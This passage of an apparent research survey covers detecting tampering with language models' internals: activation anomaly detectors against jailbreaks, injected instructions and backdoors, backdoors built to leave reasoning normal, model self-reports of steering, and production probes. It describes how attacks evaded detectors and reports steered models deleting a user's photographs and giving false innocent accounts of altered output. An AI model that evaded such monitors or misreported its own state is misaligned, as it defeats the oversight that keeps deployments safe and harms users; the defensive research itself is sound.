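The median and percentiles come from the ordinary runs. If a measure has a median of 10 and its 10th and 90th percentiles are 8 and 12, a value of 16 gives z = 6/4 = 1.5. MechAudit keeps z between −20 and 20 so that one extreme value can't outweigh the rest.

The detector computes two scores from these numbers. The first comes from an ExtraTrees classifier, a group of 400 decision trees with partly random splits, trained on known attacks and harmless runs. The second is a Mahalanobis distance fitted to harmless runs alone, using only the summary measures. The detector raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold, so a weak signal in one can't cancel a strong signal in the other.

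The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. They allowed each of the two scores 0.5%, so the total would not exceed 1% even if the scores never flagged the same harmless run. They set the thresholds using several kinds of difficult harmless input, including encoded text, long passages, quoted untrusted material and discussions of security. For each score, they used the strictest threshold that any of these kinds required.

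### Results on attacks left out of training

In the main test, Guo and colleagues trained the detector without one attack, tested it on that attack, and repeated this for all 40. The detection rate of 81.1% and false-positive rate of 0.70% cited earlier come from this test. In a harder test, they left all five attacks in a category out of training, and the detection rate was 78.1% with a false-positive rate of 0.66%. The small difference suggests that the detector didn't depend on training with similar attacks. The researchers also checked that the training and test data shared no prompts or tasks.

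The averages below come from the first test, with one attack left out at a time:

| Category | Average detection rate |
|---|---|
| Prompts optimised using the model's internal calculations | 80% |
| Prompts refined by trial and error on the model's answers | 84% |
| Harmful requests reworded or placed in a story | 73% |
| Requests hidden in ciphers, code or other formats | 87% |
| Manipulation over several turns of conversation | 83% |
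| Instructions planted in outside content or tool results | 87% |
| Poisoned document stores and memories | 90% |
| Backdoors in the model | 64% |

Backdoors are the closest of these to representation-level manipulation, because most of them work through altered weights, and they had the lowest detection rate. The average also hides large differences between models:

| Backdoor | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
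|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Prompt Injection | 77% | 13% | 67% | 53% | 43% |
| Universal Jailbreak Backdoors | 71% | 5% | 92% | 97% | 5% |
| Instructions as Backdoors | 0% | 99% | 63% | 92% | 83% |
| BadEdit | 82% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 23% |
| BadAgent | 63% | 71% | 67% | 81% | 71% |

An operator can't assume that a detection rate measured on one model applies to another, or that a detector works equally well on every type of backdoor. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) identified internal features that several backdoors had in common and used them to detect backdoors that were not in the training data. This worked less well for backdoors made by editing weights directly and for some that targeted refusal.

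MechAudit also needs harmless runs from each model it protects. On an unfamiliar model and an unfamiliar category, without a reset threshold, it caught only 5.0% of attacks. The AUROC was still 0.915, so the scores ranked most attacks above harmless runs, but the threshold was too high. An operator who changes the model or the serving software has to collect new harmless runs and reset the threshold.

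The classifier trained on other attacks caught 78.4% by itself, and adding the Mahalanobis score raised this to 81.1%. The Mahalanobis score alone caught 15.1%. It used less information than the classifier, but a tree classifier given the same summary measures as the score caught 56.9%. Training on examples of many different attacks therefore helped much more with a new attack than modeling normal traffic did.

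### Average detection and blind spots

Guo and colleagues compared MechAudit with four other detectors, using the same training and test data. Two were their own versions of published methods: PIShield, which uses one layer to detect injected instructions, and Sentinel, which combines several layers to detect jailbreaks. The other two were a linear classifier that used all layers and a text classifier that used only short sequences of words and characters. The table gives the results with one attack left out.

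| Detector | Average detection rate | False-positive rate | Lowest rate for any attack | Attacks caught at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MechAudit | 81.1% | 0.70% | 50.4% | 40 of 40 |
| Text classifier | 92.7% | 0.71% | 0.0% | 37 of 40 |
| Linear, all layers | 90.7% | 0.47% | 0.5% | 38 of 40 |
| PIShield-style | 32.1% | 0.41% | 4.3% | 0 of 40 |
| Sentinel-style | 28.1% | 0.23% | 4.5% | 0 of 40 |

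The text classifier had the best average detection rate without using the model's hidden states, probably because nearly all of these attacks put something unusual in the text. But it missed one attack every time, and an attacker who learned this would use that attack. Guo and colleagues therefore argue that a detector's lowest detection rate on any attack matters more than its average.

By that standard MechAudit did best, but its lowest detection rate, 50.4%, is an average over five models. On Qwen3-4B it missed every run of Instructions as Backdoors. Running MechAudit and the text classifier together might catch more attacks, with a combined false-positive rate of up to about 1.4%, but the study didn't test this.

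The table may understate how well the two published methods would perform in use. Their AUROCs were about 0.96, and their false-positive rates were well below the 1% limit, so looser thresholds would have caught more attacks. Both methods also received the shortened hidden states made for MechAudit, which may have left out information the original versions would use.

### What an alarm does and does not show

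MechAudit raises an alarm when the hidden states at the end of the prompt resemble those in known attacks or differ from those in ordinary runs. The model may still refuse the request or ignore the injected instruction. In one extreme case, BadEdit produced the attacker's intended result in at most 1.4% of runs on any of the five models, yet MechAudit flagged about 80% of BadEdit runs on average.

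Guo and colleagues tested whether hidden states could predict which attacks would succeed. Across 40,640 runs, the best AUROC on unfamiliar models and attacks was 0.518, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Catching 95% of successful attacks would also mean flagging 89.6% of unsuccessful ones. These predictions used hidden states from before the model began its answer, and later states might be more informative.

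Pooling runs from different attacks can make a classifier look better at predicting success than it is. Suppose one attack succeeds in 80% of runs and another in 10%. A classifier that recognises the first attack will appear to predict success, even if it can't separate that attack's successful runs from its failures. Pooling all the runs raised the AUROC on familiar models to 0.656. To avoid this problem, the researchers calculated the AUROC within each combination of attack and model and averaged the results.

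An alarm also doesn't identify the attack or show whether someone has altered the model's weights. Guo and colleagues recommend that operators save the evidence, limit what the system can do or run a second check, rather than shut the system down automatically. For example, a purchasing department that gets an alarm while comparing bids could hold the system's recommendation until someone has checked it.

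### Attacks that MechAudit-40 leaves out

None of the attackers in MechAudit-40 tried to evade the detector, and the benchmark excludes images and audio. The attacks came through prompts, conversations, retrieved documents, memory or training. None edited hidden states or caches directly, so the 81.1% figure does not show how often MechAudit would catch an intruder who alters vectors on a server.

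Some such edits might change the measures MechAudit uses, like the similarity between neighbouring layers. But MechAudit examines the hidden states only once, before the first word of the answer, so it can't detect later edits. In the espresso experiment, for example, the researchers overwrote the cache while the model was answering. The text classifier, like any text filter, would miss a direct edit at any stage.

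### A backdoor that leaves the reasoning normal

Where a detector measures can matter as much as how it computes its score. In *MirageBackdoor*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the attacker's chosen answer when a question contained a trigger phrase, while still reasoning normally about the question. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the backdoor worked on 93.7% of school mathematics problems with the trigger. Without the trigger, the model solved 66.6%, about the same as the clean model's 66.1%.

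The researchers then applied a Mahalanobis detector to the hidden states from the model's written reasoning on 200 of these problems. It flagged 10.5% with the backdoored model and 10.0% with the benign one, a difference of one problem. The average scores were almost identical, at 1,721 and 1,720. The researchers had set the threshold at the 99th percentile, which should flag about 1% of harmless problems, but the actual false alarm rate was ten times that.

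The test was small and used one small model, and the detector examined only the part of the output that the attack was designed to leave normal. Measuring the hidden states at the trigger or the final answer might have worked better. Min and colleagues' detector, Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, would at least measure a point after the trigger, but Zeng and colleagues did not try it.

Asking GPT-5 whether each answer followed from the reasoning caught 48.6% of the attacks, averaged over four sets of questions, but also flagged 38.9% of harmless answers. This check has to wait until the model being checked has finished, which added about 31% to the response time in one test.

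### A detector that does not use activations

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani point out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) that attackers who knew how activation-based detectors worked have evaded them. Their own detector could complement these because it uses a different kind of evidence. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how each change affects the model's error on trusted examples and on the input under test. The correct answer for the test input is unknown, so the detector measures error there by how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer.

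If a model processes two inputs in a similar way, the same changes to the model should help or harm its performance on both. The detector measures the correlation between the altered models' errors on the test input and their errors on trusted examples. Suppose four altered versions of the model have errors of 1, 3, 2 and 4 on a trusted example. Errors of 2, 6, 4 and 8 on the test input would be perfectly correlated with these, while errors of 5, 5, 6 and 4 would not rise and fall with them. A low average correlation suggests that the model reached its answer in an unusual way.

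A backdoor should stand out because its creator has to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, so it tends to depend on changes to the weights that hardly affect ordinary inputs. In language models, a detection method that runs each input through altered versions of the model had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor, including some that attackers had trained to evade activation-based detectors. Because every input has to be run through every altered version, the method is probably better suited to auditing a model or investigating an alarm than to screening all traffic.

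### How to design a fair test

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations of detectors that use records of agents' actions rather than hidden states. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, far more than most services would encounter. Six evaluations didn't test on data from a second source, and only one included attackers who adapted to the detector. Tests of activation monitors can have the same flaws.

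A fair test needs attacks of kinds left out of training, difficult harmless examples, a false-positive rate fixed in advance and an attacker who knows the detector. The last column below suggests how developers could apply this to vector tampering:

| Part of the test | MechAudit-40 | A test of vector tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar attacks | Leaves out whole attacks and categories | Train on steering vectors, then test on cache edits and prepared images |
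| Difficult harmless examples | Encoded text, long passages, quoted untrusted text, security discussions | Authorised steering, reused cache chunks, unusual but honest images |
| False-positive rate | Thresholds set on separate harmless runs | The same, for each use of the model |
| Informed attacker | Not included | An attacker with the detector and a copy of the model |

#### Unfamiliar attacks

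Developers should leave whole attacks, and preferably whole data sources, out of the training data, because leaving out random examples keeps the rest of the same attack in it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used 18 collections of prompts, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. With random splits, a classifier can do well on such data by recognising which collection a prompt comes from. According to Abbasi and colleagues, mixing the collections overstated the area under the curve by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points compared with leaving one out.

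The problem was worse in their own experiments. Detectors trained on AgentDrift, a set of artificial agent records, had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52 on records from AgentDojo, no better than guessing. To check whether AgentDojo was too hard, the researchers trained the same designs on part of it and tested them on the rest. The AUROCs rose to 0.74 to 0.996. But the best of these detectors was largely recognising standard phrases. Five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the records of successful attacks and in none of the harmless ones.

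A monitor trained on neither set did much better, with an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to judge whether each action serves the user's request. However, its developers had used AgentDojo to evaluate the monitor's instructions, so the score may be inflated.

#### Difficult harmless examples

The choice of harmless examples can change a result as much as the choice of attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless records but 38.7% of those designed to resemble attacks. If 2% of records were attacks, 11.7% of its alarms would be correct if all the harmless records were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all designed to resemble attacks. Developers should report the false-positive rate for each kind of harmless input. They should also say how they count failed attacks, since an operator may want an alarm for those too.

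#### A fixed false-positive rate

Developers should choose the threshold before they score the test attacks. Otherwise, they can pick a value that suits those attacks, which an operator facing new attacks can't do. They should also report the false-positive rate that the threshold actually produced, because it may differ from the target. MechAudit's rate on DeepSeek-R1-7B was 1.55%, although the target was at most 1%.

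One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors raised no false alarms on 825 harmless records, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 independent harmless examples with no false alarms.

#### An attacker who knows the detector

The test should give the attacker the detector's design but only the access that a real attacker would have. For instance, if a real attacker could only upload images, the test shouldn't let the attacker edit the cache. Guo and colleagues recommend finalizing the detector before the test. If the developers later retrain it on the attacks it missed, they need new attacks to test it again.

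The test should also measure whether an attack still works after the attacker changes it to avoid detection. Abbasi and colleagues found that one detector relied heavily on the length of the text that tools returned. When they lengthened the injected text, the detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, but they didn't check whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent. Haselhorst and colleagues did check for this kind of failure when they tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor. A full result would include how many attacks both evade the detector and still work, and how much extra effort they take.

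## Whether a model can report tampering with its own state

Probes and anomaly detectors need access to hidden states, which the customers of a hosted model don't have. But anyone who can chat with a model can ask whether something has interfered with it. Some models sometimes answer correctly, but they miss most changes unless developers train them for the task, and that training can make them less safe.

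### Injected-concept tests on Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) tested whether nine of Anthropic's Claude models could report tampering with their own state. Lindsey made steering vectors for 50 random words by taking the model's hidden state when it was about to discuss one word and subtracting the average hidden state for other words. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

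An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injection and named the right concept. It also had to report the injection before naming the concept, since a model that has already written "dust" could infer the injection from its own text. With the most favourable settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. None of the released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection.

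Most failures were plain denials, even when the vector visibly affected the answer. With "ocean" injected, one reply was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections could make the model talk only about the concept or produce garbled text.

The 20% detection rate also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", it said "yes" 20% of the time without an injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the injected concept. Vectors that don't stand for a word, which an attacker could also use, were harder to detect. Opus 4.1 reported random vectors in 9 of 100 trials, and only when they were much larger than the concept vectors.

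Another experiment suggests that tampering can change a model's account of its own actions. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into an answer where it made no sense, and Opus 4.1 later called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the earlier hidden states, the model accepted the word as intentional.

### Signals that fade before the answer

In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues repeated the test on an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, using a setup that closely resembles an attack on a KV cache. They steered the model only while it computed the cache for the first part of a conversation, then removed the steering vector and asked the model about it. The text was the same with and without steering, so any correct answer had to come from the cache.

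By default, the model almost always answered that there was no injection. The average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then applied the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers (the logit lens) to see what the model would answer if it stopped there. The difference in the probability of "yes" between runs with and without an injection was largest around layers 58 to 62 of 64, where "yes" became very likely after an injection. The difference shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

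Adding a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states to the prompt raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without. The same document had the opposite effect on another model. The table gives the average of the accuracies on altered and unaltered runs, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
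| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Oddly, the 32-billion-parameter model did best, at 84%, when given a vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" and a page of meaningless filler text. An operator would therefore have to test the wording on each model and retest it after every update.

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced some missed detections to a default "no" answer. They found features in the later layers of Gemma 3 27B that promote this answer. An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, which together can switch off the "no" features. When the researchers reset the strongest "no" features to their normal level during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

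Refusal training also suppresses reports. Removing the refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. No operator would want to remove refusals from a public service to get better reports. Training a single vector and permanently adding it to the model was less drastic, and it raised detection by about 75 percentage points on 100 new concepts without false alarms. However, the model still had to be asked about injected thoughts.

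### What a "yes" means

A correct "yes" doesn't prove that the model has identified tampering, because steering can make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared questions about injected thoughts with factual questions whose answer is "no". In the small models it studied, this general shift toward "yes" accounted for the whole effect in all 40 combinations of layer and strength. Lindsey ran similar checks, as did Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, and both found little or no shift on plain factual questions, so the shift doesn't explain every result.

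In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, in which the model must identify which of several sentences the researchers altered. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) points out that this reduces the confusion caused by yes-or-no questions.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a different objection. Lindsey's trials were either normal or steered, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. The paper added a third kind of trial, with no steering but with a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had seemed to detect steering, often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even with a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the models couldn't distinguish it from steering.

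A general alarm for unusual states could still be useful to an operator. But customers often ask models to play obsessive characters, and those conversations could set it off.

An image can also lead a model to misreport an injected concept. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injected concepts into models that process images, and the models often described the concept as something visible in the image. Correct reports returned when the researchers replaced the image's hidden states early on with those of a plain grey image. A reader would probably take the original answer for an ordinary mistake about the image.

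### Changes that affect behaviour but go unreported

Two studies by Emilio Ferrara compared models' reports with the results of probes on the same hidden states. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara altered parts of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Over 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, the models' answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. Linear probes on two of the models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

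One of those two, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but stated lower confidence after a change. Its confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with an AUROC of 0.647. That is too weak for an alarm, but it shows that stated confidence can help detect a change even when the yes-or-no answer stays the same.

The second study, Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), used a direction that earlier researchers had found to separate descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. Ferrara added this direction to Qwen2.5-32B and gave the model a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. The model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% when Ferrara added the sadness direction instead.

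Across 2,880 steered trials on neutral tasks, the same model never named the pain direction when asked what had changed. A probe distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy at the point where the model began its report. Even when the vector stayed active during the question, the model named pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength earlier researchers used. A defender who relied on the model's answers would have missed a change that made it destructive, but a suitable probe would have caught it.

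### Training models to report steering

Training greatly improves a model's ability to report tampering with its own state. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained adapters for seven models on vectors for 500 concepts, then tested them on 121 new concepts, including "violin", "betrayal" and chess notation. Half of the training data was ordinary instruction-following, to preserve the models' other abilities.

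| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

No trained model gave a false alarm on clean inputs in the main test, but with only 125 clean trials, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%. In a separate test of Gemma that varied the position of the injection, the false-alarm rate was 4% to 6%.

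As the matched-filter calculation predicts, detection depended on strength and direction. Gemma detected none of the weakest injections, 56% at twice that strength and 94% at four times. The researchers also computed vectors for the same concepts by nine other methods and gave them all the same average length:

| Cosine similarity to the kind of vector used in training | Injections detected |
|---|---|
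| 0.80–0.94 | 89–96% |
| 0.70 | 64% |
| 0.24–0.29 | 1–9% |
| About 0 (random direction) | 0% |

Some of this failure to detect changes was deliberate, because the training included random vectors and taught the models to answer that nothing was there. Fonseca Rivera and Africa count it as a success that Gemma reported nothing for 94% of random vectors, since those vectors carry no concept. An operator looking for tampering would count those cases as misses. Hahami and colleagues also warn that high accuracy after this kind of training may come from learned shortcuts. Similarly, Ferrara's trained reporters were perfect on new tasks with familiar states, but often answered "nothing" when the state itself was new.

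### The cost of the training

Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. For 150 factual questions, Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five models towards a particular wrong answer, before and after the training:

| Model | Steering succeeded before training | Steering succeeded after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
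| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

The attack succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often on the trained models than on the originals, partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, which counted as a failed attack. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers made no sense. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer the vector was meant to produce. This is worse for a defender, because a reviewer is less likely to notice a fluent wrong answer than gibberish.

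The training also weakened refusals. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of 100 harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. With the strongest steering towards compliance, the figures were 19% and 55%.

Gemma also lost much of its general ability. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Halving the adapter's strength raised the scores to 70.9% and 78.1%, but detection dropped to 43%. The Qwen models lost less.

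An operator might avoid these drawbacks by serving customers with the original model and switching the adapter on only to ask about tampering. Fonseca Rivera and Africa didn't test this. Their adapter was active throughout, so it might not work on hidden states that the original model computed.

### Sleight of Word

The tests so far ask the model a direct question, whereas *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) measures whether models comment on tampering without being asked. The benchmark alters a model's output instead of its vectors. Whenever the model writes "the", the software replaces it with an unrelated word such as "scarf", and the model continues from the altered text. Cetoli tested 19 open models on 100 simple questions, each with 101 substitute words, for a total of 10,100 trials per model.

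To measure the internal effect, the benchmark uses surprisal. If a model gave a token probability p, the token's surprisal is

s = −ln p.

A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a surprisal of 2.30. Cetoli averaged the surprisal of the eight tokens after each substitution and subtracted the average for an unaltered answer to the same question. The difference was positive for all 19 models, ranging from 0.06 to 0.54. A rise of 0.54 means the probability of a typical next token fell by about 42%.

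Three language models then judged the answers by majority vote. Four of the 19 models illustrate how little the internal effect had to do with the written reaction:

| Model | Rise in surprisal | Remarked on an odd word | Stated that a word had been replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.54 | 13% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.40 | 3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.18 | 46% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.10 | 9% | 0.0% |

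Across all models, fewer than one answer in a thousand stated that a word had been replaced. Depending on the model, between 62% and 97% of answers became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Answers that mentioned the problem usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been "trying to be playful", and Qwen2.5-14B blamed a typo in the user's question.

The rise in surprisal doesn't show that the models represented the change as interference, because any strange word makes the following text harder to predict, whoever wrote it. The models also had no reason to suspect tampering, and none had more than about 72 billion parameters. Still, the substitutions were far more obvious than a change to a hidden state, and a person reading the output would have spotted them at once.

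### Self-report as a monitor

The main advantage of self-report is that it needs no access to activations, so customers of a closed model can use it even though they can't run a probe. The answer may also name the injected concept, which would give an investigator a lead that an anomaly score doesn't. The ability could improve. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best, although capability made little difference among the others. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

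A "yes" and a "no" carry very different weight. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that someone has tampered with a model. If the model reports 20% of injections, as Opus 4.1 did, and gives a false alarm 3% of the time, which is about the highest rate consistent with none in 100 trials, the probability of tampering becomes:

| Answer | Calculation | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
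| "Yes" | 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) | 87% |
| "No" | 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.97) | 45% |

If a model says "yes" when asked whether its internal state has been tampered with, the answer would justify an investigation, at least if nothing strange in the prompt could explain it. A "no" barely changes the odds that tampering occurred. Asking the question on every request would work badly because it could produce up to 30,000 false alarms per million requests.

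More seriously, the answer comes from the system under attack. An attacker who can steer a model towards one supplier's bid may also be able to steer its answer about tampering, especially since the model already answers "no" by default. None of these studies included an attacker who tried to suppress the report, so even the low detection rates may be overestimates.

An operator must also question the model while its state is altered. If an attacker changed the cache for one conversation, asking in a new conversation would test a clean cache. An operator who suspects that a stored cache was altered could load it into a trusted copy of the model and question that copy, much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did. The copy's weights would be clean, but any altered vectors in the cache could still influence its answer.

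For operators who run their own models, a probe is a better option than self-report. Anyone who can train a model to report steering can also fit a probe to the same hidden states. The probe leaves the model's knowledge and refusals intact, and in Ferrara's tests it detected changes that the untrained models did not report. Self-report is more useful to a customer who has only the chat window. If the model unexpectedly reports a specific change, that report would be worth sending to the provider, who can recompute the vectors and check.

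## Activation monitors in production use

A customer who suspects tampering has to rely on the provider's monitoring. Several providers now run probes on the hidden states of live models, which takes very little compute. But they built these probes to detect people misusing a model or the model misbehaving, not someone altering its hidden states.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of papers from January 2026, notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed cascades that begin with a probe. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more.

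### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's system is meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version had one text classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but raised compute costs by 23.7%. It was also weak against coded language, because an answer about "food flavorings" looks harmless to an output classifier that doesn't receive the question.

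In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the answer together with the question. This halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but took 50% more compute, so they looked for a first stage that needed less.

In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange too, and the system combines the results:

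final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Combining the probe with the text classifier helps because they make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers.

### How the probe scores an answer as it appears

At each token t, the probe joins the hidden states of all layers into one long vector ψ and computes

z_t = w·ψ_t + b.

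On about 7,000 conversations from people hired to attack the system, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks when it used every layer. Using fewer layers always gave worse results. The probe did almost as well as the Haiku classifier, although it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token for a 27-billion-parameter model. Running even a 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion.

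One stray token can have a high score by chance, so the researchers trained the probe on averages over 16 tokens. With a window of four tokens, for example, scores of −3, −3, 8 and −3 average −0.25, which is below a threshold of zero, while four scores of 2 are enough to reach it. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

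Training had a further difficulty. Each example has a single label for the whole conversation, but a harmful conversation may begin innocently. If half the conversations with a certain opening turn harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% probability of harm during the opening, when nothing is wrong yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weighted each position's error by

exp(z̄_t) / Σ exp(z̄),

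where z̄_t is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers the whole conversation. With averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight, so the innocent opening hardly counts. In a harmless conversation, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the probe's most confident mistake. Averaging and weighting each reduced successful attacks, and using both worked best.

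### What the figures establish

The researchers paid people to try to make four successive systems answer eight questions about weapons. They counted a single attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
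| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute column shows how much compute the safeguards use relative to the first row. According to Anthropic, the final system uses about 1% of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The reduction is large and well supported. The probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier.

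The size of the drop in refusals depends on which system is the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% for the original system to 0.05%. In the researchers' table, the drop from the system in the first row is about a third, and the two middle systems refused less. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without blocking it. That figure may include some requests that deserved refusal.

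The gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were only as strong as the one in the first row, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time, assuming attempts succeed independently. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got all eight answers with at least half the detail.

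Attacks are also no longer limited by the skill of human testers. Anthropic tested an automated attack system against three generations of its biological weapons classifiers and compared the results with those from bounty programmes it ran on the same classifiers between April and September 2026. On the same eight questions, the automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and classifier. It took one or two days, while the bounty programmes took weeks or months.

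### Google DeepMind's probes and the problem of long inputs

Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured hidden states at one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processed the user's input. They wanted to train only on short prompts because training on inputs of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much. But the usual probes failed on long inputs when trained this way.

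A probe that averages its scores over a whole prompt can miss a harmful request in a long one, because the other tokens dilute the average. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags an average above zero. A 100-token request in a 150-token prompt gives an average of about 2.3, which raises an alarm. In a 100,000-token prompt, the same request gives an average of −0.995, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no harmful request.

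Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids dilution. The researchers' MultiMax design does this for several scoring rules and adds up the results. However, a long harmless document has many tokens, and a single odd one can cause a false alarm. Their preferred design averages the scores within every window of ten tokens, giving more weight to informative tokens, and then takes the highest average. In the toy example, with equal weights, one stray token that scores 6 among nine that score −1 gives an average of −0.3 and no alarm, while the harmful request still scores 4.

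AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, arrived at designs similar to MultiMax after about 2,500 attempts.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
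| Highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe computes a weighted average in which the hidden states determine the weights. The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

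The best probes nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash's performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade used the probe's classification when the score was very high or very low and sent the cases in between to Flash. It had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Anthropic's cascade instead sends every case with a high probe score for a second check.

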